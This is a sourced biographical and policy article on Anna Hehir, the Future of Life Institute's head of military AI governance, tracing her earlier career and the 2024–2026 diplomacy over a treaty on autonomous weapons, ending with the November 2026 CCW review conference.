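# Anna Hehir's career: diplomacy, disarmament and the Future of Life Institute

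## Autonomous weapons, the treaty talks and the Future of Life Institute

Anna Hehir is Head of Military AI Governance at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank and campaign group that wants governments to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives her that title. Military AI governance means the laws, norms and policies that limit how armed forces use artificial intelligence. FLI's undated staff biography, *Anna Hehir*, describes a decade of work in foreign policy, international governance and advocacy in Europe, Australia and North Africa.

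### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors and software determine whom or what it hits, and when. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit pre-set criteria and kills them.

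Diplomats use a longer description. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. States have since revised the draft, but this wording would exclude a system that finds a target and then waits for a person to fire, because it requires all three functions to happen without intervention.

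A remotely piloted drone falls outside it too, because a human operator chooses the target and gives the order to fire. Ukrainian civilians have described drones "hunting" them as they shop or go to school, but NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that humans still control these weapons from a distance. A weapon can use a lot of AI and terrify people without being autonomous as the treaty talks use the term.

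Some military software sifts intelligence and recommends targets but leaves an officer to approve or reject each strike. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) points to Gaza, where operators reportedly spent seconds checking and approving a target. A person formally made each decision, but Hehir argues that the approval can become hollow because people tend to trust a machine's output too much (automation bias) and the software produces targets faster than anyone can verify them. If she is right, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave much of the problem unaddressed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also counts targeting platforms, along with uncrewed aircraft and vessels, among the AI-equipped systems that armed forces have fielded faster than governments have regulated them.

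Reports differ on whether autonomous weapons are already in use. NPR cites experts who in November 2026 thought they were months away. Two months earlier, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described countries as already using weapons that can select and attack targets. Both could be true, because a drone that can pick its own target may still fly with a pilot in charge, and outside observers often struggle to tell which mode it was in.

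### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms. The CCW has 128 member states, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). They can regulate a new weapon by negotiating another protocol. Unlike a political declaration, a protocol is a legally binding instrument, which obliges the states that join it.

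Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the process. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since. In 2023 the parties told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning a draft of what an agreement might contain that left open whether it would bind anyone. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the work, had ten days of formal meetings a year for three years, with informal consultations in between. The mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's five-yearly review conference was due to decide in November what should follow.

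Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, lists the observers who attend alongside the parties: states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups. Observers can speak and suggest wording. Staff of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports disarmament talks between states, service the meetings. Only the parties make decisions, and they do so by consensus, so a proposal fails if any party objects.

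Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that backed opening negotiations on the experts' text, 70 of them CCW parties. Those 70 would win a majority vote among the 128 parties, but under the consensus rule they cannot open negotiations if any other party objects.

Besides allowing outright blocking, the rule leads states that want a strong text to cut parts of it in advance so that a reluctant government won't object. Brazil complained after the September 2026 session that the final version had lost earlier drafts' references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Campaigners use harsher language. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* accuses a small group of states of abusing the rule.

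Consensus, though, gives the states most likely to build these weapons a reason to stay in the talks, and any text that is adopted has their agreement. It has also worked before, as NPR notes, when the parties agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers.

### What governments want

Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions, counts 130 states that have expressed support for a legally binding instrument. That is more than the CCW's total membership because some of these states have never joined the convention. Support was weaker among the states most active in the talks. Russia spoke more than any other country at the March 2026 session, and of the 26 countries that spoke most often, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had declared no position.

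The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, gives the fullest recent account of each side's reasons. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so it is more reliable for the arguments than for the exact words.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand all asked for a mandate to negotiate. Their main argument, as Austria put it, was that after ten years of talks, another round would not resolve what the last had left open. Austria also feared that each country would otherwise interpret existing law in its own way, and New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. Most of these states favour a two-tier design that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the prohibition to cover weapons that target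 people and weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that a machine may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and the laws of war forbid attacks on both.

Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that nobody had made a convincing case for extra restrictions in advance. Russia accepts that humans must keep control but wants each state to choose how. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, presumably because more accurate weapons would kill fewer bystanders.

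The United States spoke mostly about how to proceed. Its delegation wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, including when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it, and proposed that states voluntarily share their practice. That statement did not rule out a treaty, but the United States has shown more open opposition elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that it vigorously opposed a negotiating mandate at the UN General Assembly. By November 2026, according to NPR, it was proposing a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines.

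Some states hold more conditional views that fall between these camps. India wants deliberation to continue and warns against stigmatising a technology that also has peaceful uses. France would accept a negotiating mandate but offered to settle for whatever could win consensus. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons refused to join, which may be the most serious objection to moving fast.

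The strength of that objection depends on whether a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it. The landmine ban is the usual test case. Frustrated governments moved the landmine negotiations out of the UN process and produced the Ottawa Convention. The United States never ratified it but, according to NPR, stopped deploying landmines over time and reduced its stockpile. This is some evidence in favour of a treaty, although landmines were an old weapon that armies could give up without losing much, while autonomous weapons are new and several powers are investing in them.

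### The General Assembly as a way round

The General Assembly attracts campaigners because it votes. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre names Russia, Belarus and North Korea as the three against, and China, India and Israel among those that abstained. The vote on the next resolution, a year later, was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The Assembly also includes countries that never joined the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* emphasised this when the 2024 text led to talks in New York open to every state.

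So far the majority has used this power cautiously. The New York talks of 2025 were informal consultations, and Human Rights Watch blames American opposition for the lack of anything stronger. The 2025 resolution sent the matter back to Geneva, calling on the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The General Assembly can vote to open treaty talks over a minority's objections, but those states would not have to sign the resulting treaty.

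This is partly why many supporters of a treaty still preferred Geneva in 2026. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks, arguing that several parallel forums would deepen the divisions. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said the goal could not wait indefinitely. FLI itself urged states to go elsewhere only in November 2026, in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

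On 25 August, days before the expert group's last session, the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for urgent rules, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. They called the group's work an ideal basis for negotiations.

### Disarmament, arms control and verification

Disarmament means removing weapons, while arms control means limiting them by agreement between states. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of each in its history of nuclear treaties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, which the two signed in 1991, let each side keep up to 6,000 warheads. The labels overlap in practice, and specialists often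 call the INF Treaty arms control even though it removed a whole class of weapon.

Verification means checking whether the parties to an arms agreement are keeping it. Under the early nuclear agreements, each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. The INF Treaty added on-site inspections, and START I came with a 74-page protocol on how to conduct them. What states can agree to verify also shapes what they can agree to ban. Around 1960 Washington and Moscow discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In the 1963 treaty they banned only the tests they could detect from afar, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

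Autonomous weapons would make this harder. An inspector can count missiles, but a software change could make a remotely piloted quadcopter autonomous by the next day.

Verification and treaty advocacy are different jobs, and a career in this field can include either. Someone who works on verification takes a text that states have already accepted, works out what it obliges them to do, and compares that with declarations, inspections and images. VERTIC (the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre), a London charity, specialises in this work. An advocate for a new treaty tries to persuade governments to start negotiating and to accept particular rules, before there are any agreed obligations to check. Success depends on coalitions, public pressure and draft wording. The two jobs overlap when an advocate has to explain how anyone would know that a proposed rule was being broken.

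### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its founding to 2014 and describes its purpose as steering powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs it, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It now has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It also funded research in its early days. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced $7 million for 37 teams working on AI safety, with money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project.

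The same newsletter reported on the open letter on autonomous weapons. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits the idea to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, presented the letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. FLI helped to organise the letter, hosted it and verified the signatures. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories within about a day. Press coverage, such as Fortune (2015), led with Musk, Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

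The letter's signatories argued that if one major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, others will follow. Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons need no rare or expensive materials. The signatories expected mass production to make them cheap enough to reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find a machine that can kill selected people especially useful. They acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines saves the lives of the owner's troops, but answered that it also makes it easier to go to war. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

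Their forecast that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" has held up well. The demand was less precise, and states were still arguing in 2026 over what human control requires.

FLI's policy staff try to turn positions like this into law. They publish articles and statements, respond to government announcements, and bring officials together. In September 2026, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and others. Hehir's April 2026 article makes a more detailed request than the letter did. It calls for binding national and international rules that make a human responsible for every targeting decision, require lawyers and ethicists to review a system before it is deployed, require developers to verify that it is reliable, and strictly limit where, when and how armed forces may use it.

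## Education and work before the Future of Life Institute

Almost everything public about Hehir's life before she joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI) comes from a short, undated staff biography on its website. *Events by Anna Hehir*, a page on the events site Agor, uses nearly the same wording but gives her newer job title. A shorter FLI biography on Tech Policy Press leaves out her degrees and all her earlier employers. The three versions agree, but this is weak corroboration because they clearly share an origin.

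There is no particular reason to doubt the text, since Hehir works with governments and somebody would probably notice an invented embassy job. But it gives no start or end date for any post, and it may not list the jobs in chronological order. It describes work "over the past decade", and Agor's version keeps that phrase after the change of title, so it is unclear when the decade ended.

### Degrees

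Hehir studied French and Modern Standard Arabic at the University of Melbourne, graduating with a Bachelor of Arts. Hehir also has a master's degree in Human Rights and Humanitarian Action from the Paris School of International Affairs at Sciences Po, a French university best known for political science.

Neither degree is technical, but the master's is relevant to the autonomous weapons debate, much of which concerns humanitarian law. The Future of Life Institute gives no thesis topic, specialism or graduation year, so it is unknown whether Hehir studied weapons or the laws of war in Paris.

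The bachelor's degree presumably came first. Hehir could have taken the master's before, during or after the embassy job, since the embassy and the graduate school are both in Paris.

### The Australian Embassy in France

Hehir's longest post listed in the biography is six years as a Policy Officer at the Australian Embassy in France, working for Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. A policy officer might represent the government or report home on almost any subject, from trade to defence, and the Future of Life Institute does not specify which subjects Hehir covered.

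It also does not specify the type of contract. Embassies employ both diplomats posted from home and locally hired staff, and the title Policy Officer does not show which Hehir was. It is fair to say that Hehir worked in diplomacy, but "former diplomat" goes further than the evidence, because a diplomat is strictly someone with diplomatic status.

If the decade in the biography covers every post, those six years leave about four for the UN work, the campaigns and the first period at FLI, unless some of them overlapped. They may well have, because people often campaign alongside a job or a degree.

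The biographies also mention work in North Africa but name no country, employer or project there. Hehir's Arabic would have been useful in the region, so the claim is easy to believe. Apart from the campaigns, the posts the biographies name were in France and Geneva. One of the campaigns was for an Australian charity.

### UNODA in Geneva

Hehir has also worked in Geneva at UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This is the earlier job most clearly related to Hehir's present subject, because UNODA staff service the CCW talks.

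UNODA also supports other agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ weapons. The biographies do not identify Hehir's team or the treaties it handled, so there is no basis for saying that she worked on autonomous weapons at the UN.

They don't give a job title or length of service either. "Worked at" could mean a staff contract, a consultancy or an internship. UN rules class interns as "gratis personnel" rather than staff, according to Swissinfo's *In pricey Geneva, UN interns use May 1 demo to demand pay* (2019).

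### The Fair Internship Initiative

The Fair Internship Initiative, one of two organisations for which Hehir managed advocacy campaigns, campaigned against those rules. Interns and young professionals from dozens of UN agencies have used it since 2015 to press for changes to the UN's internship programme. Hehir therefore cannot have started working for it before 2015, which is the only useful limit on the dates of her early posts.

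The Initiative mainly argued that unpaid internships shut out people who cannot afford them. Swissinfo published its article, *Unpaid, disempowered and overworked*, in 2019. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's central administration, had almost 2,200 unpaid interns in 2017, up from 1,516 in 2006, while the number of junior jobs fell. Its policy also prohibited any help with interns' living costs, medical insurance or travel. Half of the interns came from seven countries, most of them rich.

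The Initiative also cited a global survey in which around half of UN interns reported insecure housing and a third could not afford enough food. Shortly before António Guterres became Secretary-General in 2017, Trinity News reported that 78 per cent of interns could not have managed without family support.

Interns with complaints may be more likely to answer these surveys, which would bias the results. The surveys also miss everyone who never applied because of the cost, a group central to the Initiative's case. The nationality figures are stronger evidence because they come from official UN data.

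The Initiative's main demand was pay. According to Trinity News, it also wanted fair representation among interns and a contact point in the UN's human resources structure, which would monitor the diversity of each intake and help new interns move to Geneva. Some interns objected to the work itself. One told the Initiative that they wrote funding proposals and went on missions, much as junior professional staff do.

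The UN replied that only member states could change the arrangement, so during 2018 and 2019 the campaigners met more than fifty diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva. They hoped that at least one government would submit a General Assembly resolution on internship pay, and they aimed to meet 100 missions in Geneva alone. A 2018 report by the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's independent oversight body, helped their case by recommending that interns receive a stipend, annual and sick leave, and access to the UN's justice system.

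In February 2019 interns in Geneva took part in a strike with groups in New York, Bangkok, Montreal, Brussels and Copenhagen. On 1 May dozens of interns joined a march in Geneva behind a banner that read "Pay Your Interns".

Campaigners for a weapons treaty lobby in much the same way. They visit missions, look for a few governments willing to sponsor a text, and try to build support before a vote. There isn't enough evidence to say that this similarity explains how Hehir learned to lobby. The Future of Life Institute does not identify the campaigns she managed or say when they ran. The Initiative's 2019 article doesn't name any of its campaigners, and the spokesperson at the May march was Albert Barseghyan.

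By then the UN's children's agency (UNICEF) and refugee agency (UNHCR) had begun to pay interns. In 2018 the member states of the World Health Organization had voted unanimously to give all its interns financial support from January 2020. UN Women and the UN Development Programme planned to do the same at around that time.

It is hard to tell how much of this the Initiative caused. The International Labour Organization had already been paying its interns for some years, and agencies could copy one another without any lobbying. The campaign had less success with the Secretariat, which includes UNODA. In 2019 the UN's Geneva office set up a nine-person team and gave it 100 days to find ways of covering some or all of interns' living costs, but Barseghyan dismissed this as a "rebranding exercise". Pennifold (2023) wrote in *Fighting for Pay*, an article in a Geneva student newspaper, that hundreds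 of UN interns still faced the prospect of working without pay in one of the world's most expensive cities.

### The Oaktree Foundation

Hehir's other campaign work was for the Oaktree Foundation, an Australian youth organisation that set out to end extreme poverty. Hugh Evans and Nic Mackay founded it in 2003. On its GoFundraise page, *The Oaktree Foundation Australia*, Oaktree says it raises Australians' awareness of poverty, raises money for local organisations overseas, and presses Australia's leaders to act.

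As part of its political work in 2016, Oaktree announced a three-day event called the Stakeout, to be run with another group, Campaign for Australian Aid, about a week before the federal election. According to its press release, *Young change-makers putting poverty on the election agenda* (2016), more than 500 young people would go to some of the country's most marginal electorates, where a small shift in votes can decide the seat, and talk to voters about overseas aid and climate finance. Oaktree's chief executive, Chris Wallace, said that Australia's aid budget was the lowest it had ever been. Oaktree issued the release before the event, so it doesn't show how many people took part.

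Oaktree wanted to make aid an election issue so that politicians would have to respond to voters, while the Initiative lobbied diplomats directly. Hehir may have used either method, or both.

The Stakeout may have had nothing to do with Hehir. The release does not mention her, and Oaktree's head of campaigns at the time was Tim Lo Surdo. Oaktree had existed for well over a decade by 2016, so its history doesn't help with dates either. It may since have closed. CivicGraph's *The Oaktree Foundation Australia*, an entry in an online directory of funders, lists it as winding up by December 2025, but the directory is a second-hand source.

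### Verification and VERTIC

Hehir's biographies describe none of the posts as verification work, and they do not mention VERTIC, the London charity that specialises in it.

VERTIC studies how to monitor treaties, trains officials and helps governments write their treaty obligations into national law. It dates from 1986, and its bulletin, Trust & Verify, first came out in 1989, according to an anniversary article in the bulletin (2019). In 2023 its staff launched an interactive model of North Korea's nuclear fuel cycle with two partner institutes and ran a three-day workshop in Sierra Leone on the laws the country would need to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention.

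The bulletin also prints staff lists, and Hehir is missing from three of them:

- The winter 2018 list in Trust & Verify (2018) has 13 people, including a volunteer, and a separate list has 14 outside consultants.
- The December 2023 issue, which includes work by Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues on preventing incidents at sea, also lists 13 people, two of whom had already left.
- The July 2025 issue of Trust & Verify lists 14.

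This is decent evidence against a long recent career at VERTIC, but it can't exclude a short stay, because the lists are years apart and not always complete. The 2018 issue welcomed a new researcher, Cristina Rotaru, who had joined that July, but its staff list omitted Rotaru. VERTIC's *Building Trust Through Verification* also mentions an internship programme, and none of the three lists has a category for interns.

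Still, a gap in the lists is no reason to suppose that Hehir worked at VERTIC. No published record of Hehir working there was found, so an account of their career should not include it.

UNODA is an office of the United Nations and VERTIC is an independent charity, so a job at UNODA is no evidence of one at VERTIC. Someone might confuse the two because they work together. In October 2018 they held a seminar in New York on helping more countries take part in verifying nuclear disarmament, and the head of UNODA's branch for weapons of mass destruction chaired it. In March 2024 they ran a workshop on preparing experts for UN missions, focused on investigating the alleged use of biological weapons. Some UNODA staff clearly deal with verification, but it is unknown whether Hehir was one of them.

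## Work at the Future of Life Institute and present role

Hehir was working for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) by February 2023. On 16 February, she and a colleague, Mark Brakel, hosted a panel on military AI and autonomous weapons with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to FLI's newsletter for that month (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The panel took place in The Hague at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments discuss how armed forces should use AI.

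No dated announcement of Hehir's appointment has been found, and FLI's biographies give no start date. Hehir had joined by the time of the panel, but may have arrived weeks or years earlier. How they got the job is also unknown.

### Job titles

Hehir has had at least three titles at FLI, and possibly four:

- Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems, in the undated staff biography from the Future of Life Institute.
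- Autonomous weapons lead, in Axios's *Anna Hehir: Banning the most dangerous autonomous weapons* (2024), a podcast interview from April 2024. FLI used the same title in a newsletter, *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, which the Future of Life Institute's archive dates to 3 May 2024.
- Head of Military AI, in a 2025 podcast description on Mofibo, a Danish audio service.
- Head of Military AI Governance, in the Future of Life Institute's announcement of September 2026.

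Program Manager is probably the earliest of Hehir's titles, since it sounds the most junior, but that is a guess. "Head of Military AI" may be a podcast host's shortening of the current title. Broadcasters are often imprecise about names and titles. At the end of the Axios episode, the host called Hehir "AI and military lead", and the transcript spells Hehir as "Hare".

Sometime between May 2024 and September 2026, FLI widened Hehir's title from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. Hehir's April 2026 article fits the wider title because it deals with targeting software that leaves a person to approve each strike. But Hehir was already talking about that kind of problem in 2024, so the new title may not have changed the work much.

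### Place in the policy team

FLI's staff page, *Our people*, lists 20 people under policy. Brakel, the Global Director of Policy, comes first and the others are listed alphabetically by first name, so Hehir's place near the top doesn't indicate seniority. Two colleagues have similar titles: Michael Kleinman is Head of U.S. Policy and Risto Uuk is Head of European Policy and Research.

Several other colleagues work on related subjects. Ann Deer leads on engagement with the UN, Imane Bello on multilateral engagement, José Jaime Villalobos on multilateral governance and Hamza Chaudhry on AI and national security. Any of them might have a reason to follow the treaty talks, and FLI does not explain how they divide the work or who reports to whom. "Head of" could mean that Hehir runs a team or works on the subject alone.

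The Future of Life Institute describes its policy team's task on autonomous weapons as "mobilising countries behind a new treaty". Hehir touched on this work in the Axios interview, mentioning discussions with governments and diplomats "behind the scenes". These discussions leave little public record, and the visible part of the job is mostly communication.

Hehir writes *The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter* with Maggie Munro, FLI's Communications Strategist. It comes out monthly and covers policymaking and the weapons themselves. In spring 2024 Hehir appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* to discuss how the spread of autonomous weapons could escalate conflicts. Around the same time FLI launched Autonomous Weapons Watch, a database of such weapons, though it is unclear whether Hehir was involved.

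Apart from the newsletter, Hehir has published few articles under their own name. The April 2026 article is the main example, and Tech Policy Press has a contributor page for Hehir. Most of Hehir's public arguments have been made in interviews.

### The argument for a treaty

Hehir made the case at most length on the Axios podcast, to its host Niala Boodhoo. Hehir shared the ICRC's concern about surrender and said that an algorithm cannot interpret raised hands or a white flag in a split second. They also argued that programming a weapon to obey the law would not be enough. International law may permit killing a child who is taking part in the fighting, but Hehir said a human soldier would never do it.

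Boodhoo objected that soldiers were already killing children in wars, and that machines might make more ethical decisions. Hehir turned to the related claim that robots save soldiers' lives and replied, as the 2015 open letter had, that robots make it easier to go to war. That's a reasonable worry, but it doesn't answer Boodhoo's question of whether a machine would behave worse than the soldiers who fight wars. Hehir offered no evidence either way.

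Hehir also said that armies lack the data to train these systems properly. Enemies don't share images of their own forces and can tamper with the data an army collects, and training exercises differ from real combat. She was describing the technology in 2024, and arguments based on its inaccuracy get weaker as the software improves.

In 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap drones with some autonomy to counter China's larger forces. Hehir imagined large numbers of such weapons around Taiwan with no people nearby. A clash could start and spread before anyone understood what had triggered it, and the states involved have nuclear weapons. More accurate targeting would do little to prevent this escalation, since the danger comes from speed and from the absence of people who could stop it.

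Boodhoo asked whether the United States would lose a major advantage if it held back while China pressed on. Hehir answered, "It's not an arms race. It's a suicide race." Hehir cited the precedent of biological and chemical weapons, which major powers once saw as exciting new technology but later agreed to give up because the risks outweighed the benefits.

Hehir says the agreements came about because the major powers decided they were better off without the weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia had reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

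Hehir wanted a treaty that would prohibit weapons people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target humans, and regulate the rest. Hehir accepted that some autonomy in weapons would stay. FLI's campaign material has a narrower focus. It calls the weapons "slaughterbots" and defines them as weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill human targets. Hehir's definition on Axios also included submarines and aircraft that fly alongside crewed planes.

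They wanted governments to act quickly because "autonomous weapons are here". Hehir said the first use was believed to have been in Libya in 2020, with a Turkish-sold Kargu drone, and that both sides in Ukraine were using autonomous targeting. They thought use in Gaza "highly probable" but acknowledged it was hard to confirm without journalists and aid groups on the ground. Reports still differed in late 2026 on whether such weapons were in use. If Hehir was right about Libya, by 2024 it was too late to prevent the first use, and a treaty could only limit the weapons' spread. Hehir expected police forces and border guards to adopt them if governments set no rules.

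Boodhoo also asked about terrorists. Hehir said an attack could already have happened a year or two earlier, but rejected the idea that it was inevitable. Armed groups could also use biological weapons, they said, but safeguards make that harder.

### Whether a treaty needs the major powers

In April 2024 Hehir had little hope of getting a treaty through the CCW, where any one state can block a decision. They said Russia and some other military states were holding it hostage, and that Russia was "just not going to" agree. Hehir wanted to move the issue to the General Assembly in New York, which has more members from Africa and Asia and would need only a two-thirds majority. They claimed that supporters already had that majority.

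That was probably optimistic, since two thirds of the Assembly's 193 members is 129, and Hehir put support for a treaty at "over a hundred". Abstentions would have lowered the number needed, so the claim is not absurd. The Assembly's later resolutions on the subject passed with more than 160 votes, but they didn't open treaty negotiations, and some governments that voted for them might not have supported doing so.

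A majority in New York could not make Russia or the United States join. Hehir thought in 2024 that the major powers might accept rules presented in a way that let them look strong. Hehir pointed out that Washington and Beijing both opposed letting algorithms launch nuclear weapons, and said that many governments and militaries privately wanted regulation. Outsiders cannot check what diplomats told Hehir in private, but the public actions of the American and Russian delegations in 2026 suggest that they did not want binding regulation, if they wanted any at all.

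By the time of the 2025 podcast, Hehir was arguing that a treaty could make a meaningful difference even if key states stayed out. The host had spent several days at UN consultations in New York, probably the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, held on 12 and 13 May. Officials from 96 countries attended that meeting, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025).

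The podcast's description gives Hehir's conclusion but not her reasons. The Axios interview contains a hint. Hehir said there that campaigners should know which governments are pursuing these weapons so that they can hold those governments accountable once a treaty exists. She seems to think that a treaty creates a standard people can use against a government whether or not it has signed.

Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has given the best reason to doubt this. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes his warning from February 2026 that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". China, Israel, Russia and the United States had just refused to sign a joint declaration at the third REAIM summit, in Spain. That makes them unlikely to sign a treaty,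 and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries that were not going to build the most capable weapons anyway.

A treaty could still affect the countries that buy autonomous weapons. Hehir's example from Libya involved a weapon that a Turkish company sold, and a treaty that bound enough customers would shrink the market even if Turkey never joined. Hehir is not known to have made this argument, and such a treaty would do nothing about the largest armies, which have their own manufacturers. It would probably slow the spread of autonomous weapons more than it would restrain a war between major powers, the danger Hehir described around Taiwan.

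### The New York forum in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's week of high-level meetings, FLI co-sponsored a forum at Nigeria House in New York with the governments of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines. The ICRC, the UN's human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders, were also sponsors. The sponsors wanted the CCW's review conference in November to start treaty negotiations.

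Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the time for discussing where to act was over. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, wanted rules that preserve human control while "assuring states that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests".

Hehir called the forum "a pivotal moment" and said that the clear next step was to launch negotiations, because states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text" and the public overwhelmingly supported binding rules. FLI's announcement contains no polling figures for the claim about public support.

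Hehir was referring to the report that the CCW's expert group had adopted earlier that month. Other supporters of a treaty were less impressed with it. Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament talks in the newsletter Spoiler Alert, called it "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the forum that the report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". Hehir was right that states had adopted it by consensus, but "draft text" could suggest a draft treaty. The experts' mandate had left open whether their work would lead to anything binding, so a government could accept the report and still oppose a treaty.

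Almost everything known about the forum comes from FLI, which helped to organise it. Every speaker FLI quoted wanted rules. FLI did not report whether anyone attended from the American or Russian governments, which the organisers most needed to persuade.

### The November review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, according to a Politico report cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Delegates got round this by meeting informally.

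Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. One suggested change would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

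At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 both terms were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

Russia was the most visible opponent of binding rules, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted them. France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium and Brazil, all sponsors of the September forum, softened their positions in the last hours, as did Ireland. A Brazilian diplomat said that they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

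FLI responded the same day with *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, a statement by its chair, Max Tegmark. Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years "with no meaningful solution in sight". He blamed the consensus rule and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The statement does not quote Hehir, so it is evidence of FLI's position but not of her own reaction.

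Other campaigners were also unhappy, though some put it more mildly. Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle called the outcome "disappointing", and the ICRC expressed regret. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, was more positive. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that Thoni expected the next two years to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. That would resemble the two-tier treaty Hehir wants, but it is Thoni's interpretation, and delegates had removed the reference to prohibitions from the text a few hours earlier.

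"Empty" seems too strong. The previous mandate called for experts to produce only elements of a possible instrument, while the new one calls for the instrument itself and sets a date. Before the conference, Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* had warned that "ban or bust" talk encourages a narrow idea of success and can hide points states agree on. Tegmark's statement is open to that criticism.

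His claims about the procedure were better supported. States must write the instrument by consensus, and Løvold points out that turning it into a binding protocol would require another decision at a later CCW meeting. Russia or the United States could block it at either stage. The agreement may produce a useful document by 2028, but it does little to make a treaty more likely than it was before the conference.

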